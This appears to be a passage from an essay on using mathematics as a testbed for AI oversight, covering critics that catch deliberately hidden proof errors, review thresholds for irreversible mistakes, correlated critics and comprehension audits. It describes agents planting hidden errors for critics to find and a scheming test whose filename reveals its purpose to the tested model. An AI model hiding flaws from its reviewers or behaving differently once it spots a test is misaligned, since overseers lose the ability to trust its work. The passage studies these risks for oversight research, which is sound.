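Mathematics is a safe place to study deliberate errors. Researchers can train one model to write convincing flawed proofs and measure how many of the flaws a critic finds, because they can establish whether a proof is correct without relying on either model. Bowkis and colleagues recommend a similar exercise for safety research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. A critic's recall on deliberate errors is much more relevant to overseeing a misaligned system than its recall on authors' honest mistakes. But the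 result applies only to opponents about as capable as the one in the test, because a stronger system may find weaknesses in the critic that the weaker one missed.

### Mistakes that cannot be taken back

A false theorem can waste years of other people's work, but its authors can usually withdraw it, as Guan and Yogev did with the main claim of their cryptography paper. Some mistakes in AI work can't be undone, since an agent might delete the only copy of a dataset, or a company might release model weights that it can't recall.

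This affects how good a critic's record has to be. Let p be the chance of a serious error after a clean report, L the loss if the overseer accepts the error, and c the cost of a specialist review that would catch it. She can reasonably skip the review if

p < c / L

In the earlier example with a 6% base rate, p was 1.6%. Suppose a review takes 20 hours. If a false theorem would take 200 hours to put right, the threshold is 10%, so she can skip the review. If an irreversible action would do damage equivalent to 100,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and she needs to do the review. To show from experience that p is below 0.02%, she would need about 15,000 accepted pieces of work with no serious errors, far more than the 200 preprints in MathErrataBench.

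Bowkis and colleagues see this as the main reason that safety research cannot rely on the way other sciences correct themselves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led physicists to drop the idea. But a company that wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe may discover the error only after deploying the model. Less dramatic errors can also be expensive to fix. Bodkin and colleagues note that an error in research code may end up in a trained model, where it is hard to detect and may require retraining to fix.

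Companies can make many actions reversible by keeping backups, limiting what an agent can do or deploying a model in stages. Leike adds that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves and more trustworthy, while they can still read and understand its work. In his view, it can then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that this plan relies on a series of safety assessments, each of which must be right before the next model is used.

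How much harm a mistake would do does not affect how often a critic is right, so a critic's record in mathematics is just as informative when the stakes are high. But that record cannot establish the very low error rates that irreversible decisions require, so for those decisions the overseer needs safeguards that still work when the critic is wrong.

### Critics trained like the author

Unlike Lean's kernel, an AI critic has often been trained on the same data as the model whose work it checks, and even critics from different companies tend to miss the same errors. In mathematics, a proof checker, a counterexample or a specialist can eventually expose an error that both author and critic missed. With a research plan, there may be nothing to expose such an error.

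Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer may not think to check for it. A critic from the same model family as the agent might see nothing odd in the name.

Ding and colleagues found few outside checks in the research systems they surveyed. Nine systems used the results of one experiment to choose the next. Seven relied on an internal score or a similar automatic measure to do this, and an eighth system's developers claimed a feedback loop without showing how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that did not use a language model, relied on an outside check, a physical measurement. These counts are approximate, since a second reader, working from the abstracts of ten papers, agreed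 with the first about a system's level of autonomy only half the time.

An overseer can use mathematics to measure how often each critic misses the same errors as the author, and choose the critic with the least overlap. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but two models that make different mistakes in algebra may still share assumptions about what makes a good experiment.

People are the other source of independence. A commenter on Leike's post objected that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that research by one model, or a few similar ones, would lack these checks. Leike shared this concern but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and work around them. People can do this only if they still understand the research.

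### What people have to understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to find out whether the people responsible for a piece of research understood it when they approved it. An independent auditor picks the research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it in advance. The people responsible then attend a meeting at short notice and explain the work, as in a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

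At least one team member must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the research process. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field can do that reliably. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

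If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one, while 90 audits are needed when f is 5%. Like the critics' records, these figures assume that cases are independent.

A formal proof greatly reduces how much people need to understand. Miranda says he needs to keep in mind only the statement, definitions and assumptions, and can leave the rest to Lean. The research manager has no equivalent short statement that would let her ignore the code and experiments. This is the strongest practical objection to using mathematics as a model for oversight, because a method that works by reducing what people have to read may not reduce it much for her.

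People seem to be reading less anyway. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments do not prove less understanding, and AI companies' internal projects may differ, but the trend counts against Leike's reply.

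*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, adds that people judge their own understanding badly, and that the least competent judge it worst. A manager's sense that she understands the report is therefore weak evidence that she does. An audit is a better test, but nobody has tried one at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues consider their grading standards immature. An audit also would not show whether the research is correct, since a team can thoroughly understand an experiment and still share a mistaken assumption about what it means.

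### Whether mathematics sets an upper bound

A defender of the testbed can accept all six differences and use them to argue that it can rule out bad critics. If truth is clearest in mathematics, a critic that fails there shouldn't be trusted anywhere else, even though a good mathematical record might not qualify a critic to check research plans.

This is strictly true when the other work contains the mathematics. Suppose the manager's report has one error in a statistical derivation and another in the interpretation of the result, and she needs the critic to find both. The critic's chance of finding both cannot exceed its chance of finding the error in the derivation. If it finds 60% of errors in such derivations, it will find both errors at most 60% of the time, however well it judges interpretations.

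The inference is also reasonable when a critic fails because of a general habit, such as inventing faults or losing track of long documents, because a research plan gives it at least as many opportunities to do the same. But the inference does not hold in general. Truth in mathematics is clear to whoever scores the critic once a counterexample or a formal proof has settled the matter. The critic has to find the error without that help, which may be very hard.

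*Ascertaining Learning* distinguishes bounded checks, which take less effort than producing the work, from unbounded checks, which require full competence in the subject. It gives proof-checking as an example of an unbounded check. A critic that cannot follow a doctoral-level proof may still reliably notice that two tables in a report use different test sets.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better in law than in mathematics, which contradicts the general rule. An overseer who rejected it because of its mathematics results would have lost one of the two best critics of legal arguments. The comparison between fields is rough, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that performance in mathematics sets a strict upper bound on performance in other fields.

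An overseer who uses mathematics to rule out critics should therefore choose mathematics that resembles part of the work. For the sixty-page report, that could mean statistical derivations spread across a long document, with code and data attached and some errors hidden by another model. A critic that misses most of those errors should not check the report's statistics, though it may still be useful for finding mismatched test sets.
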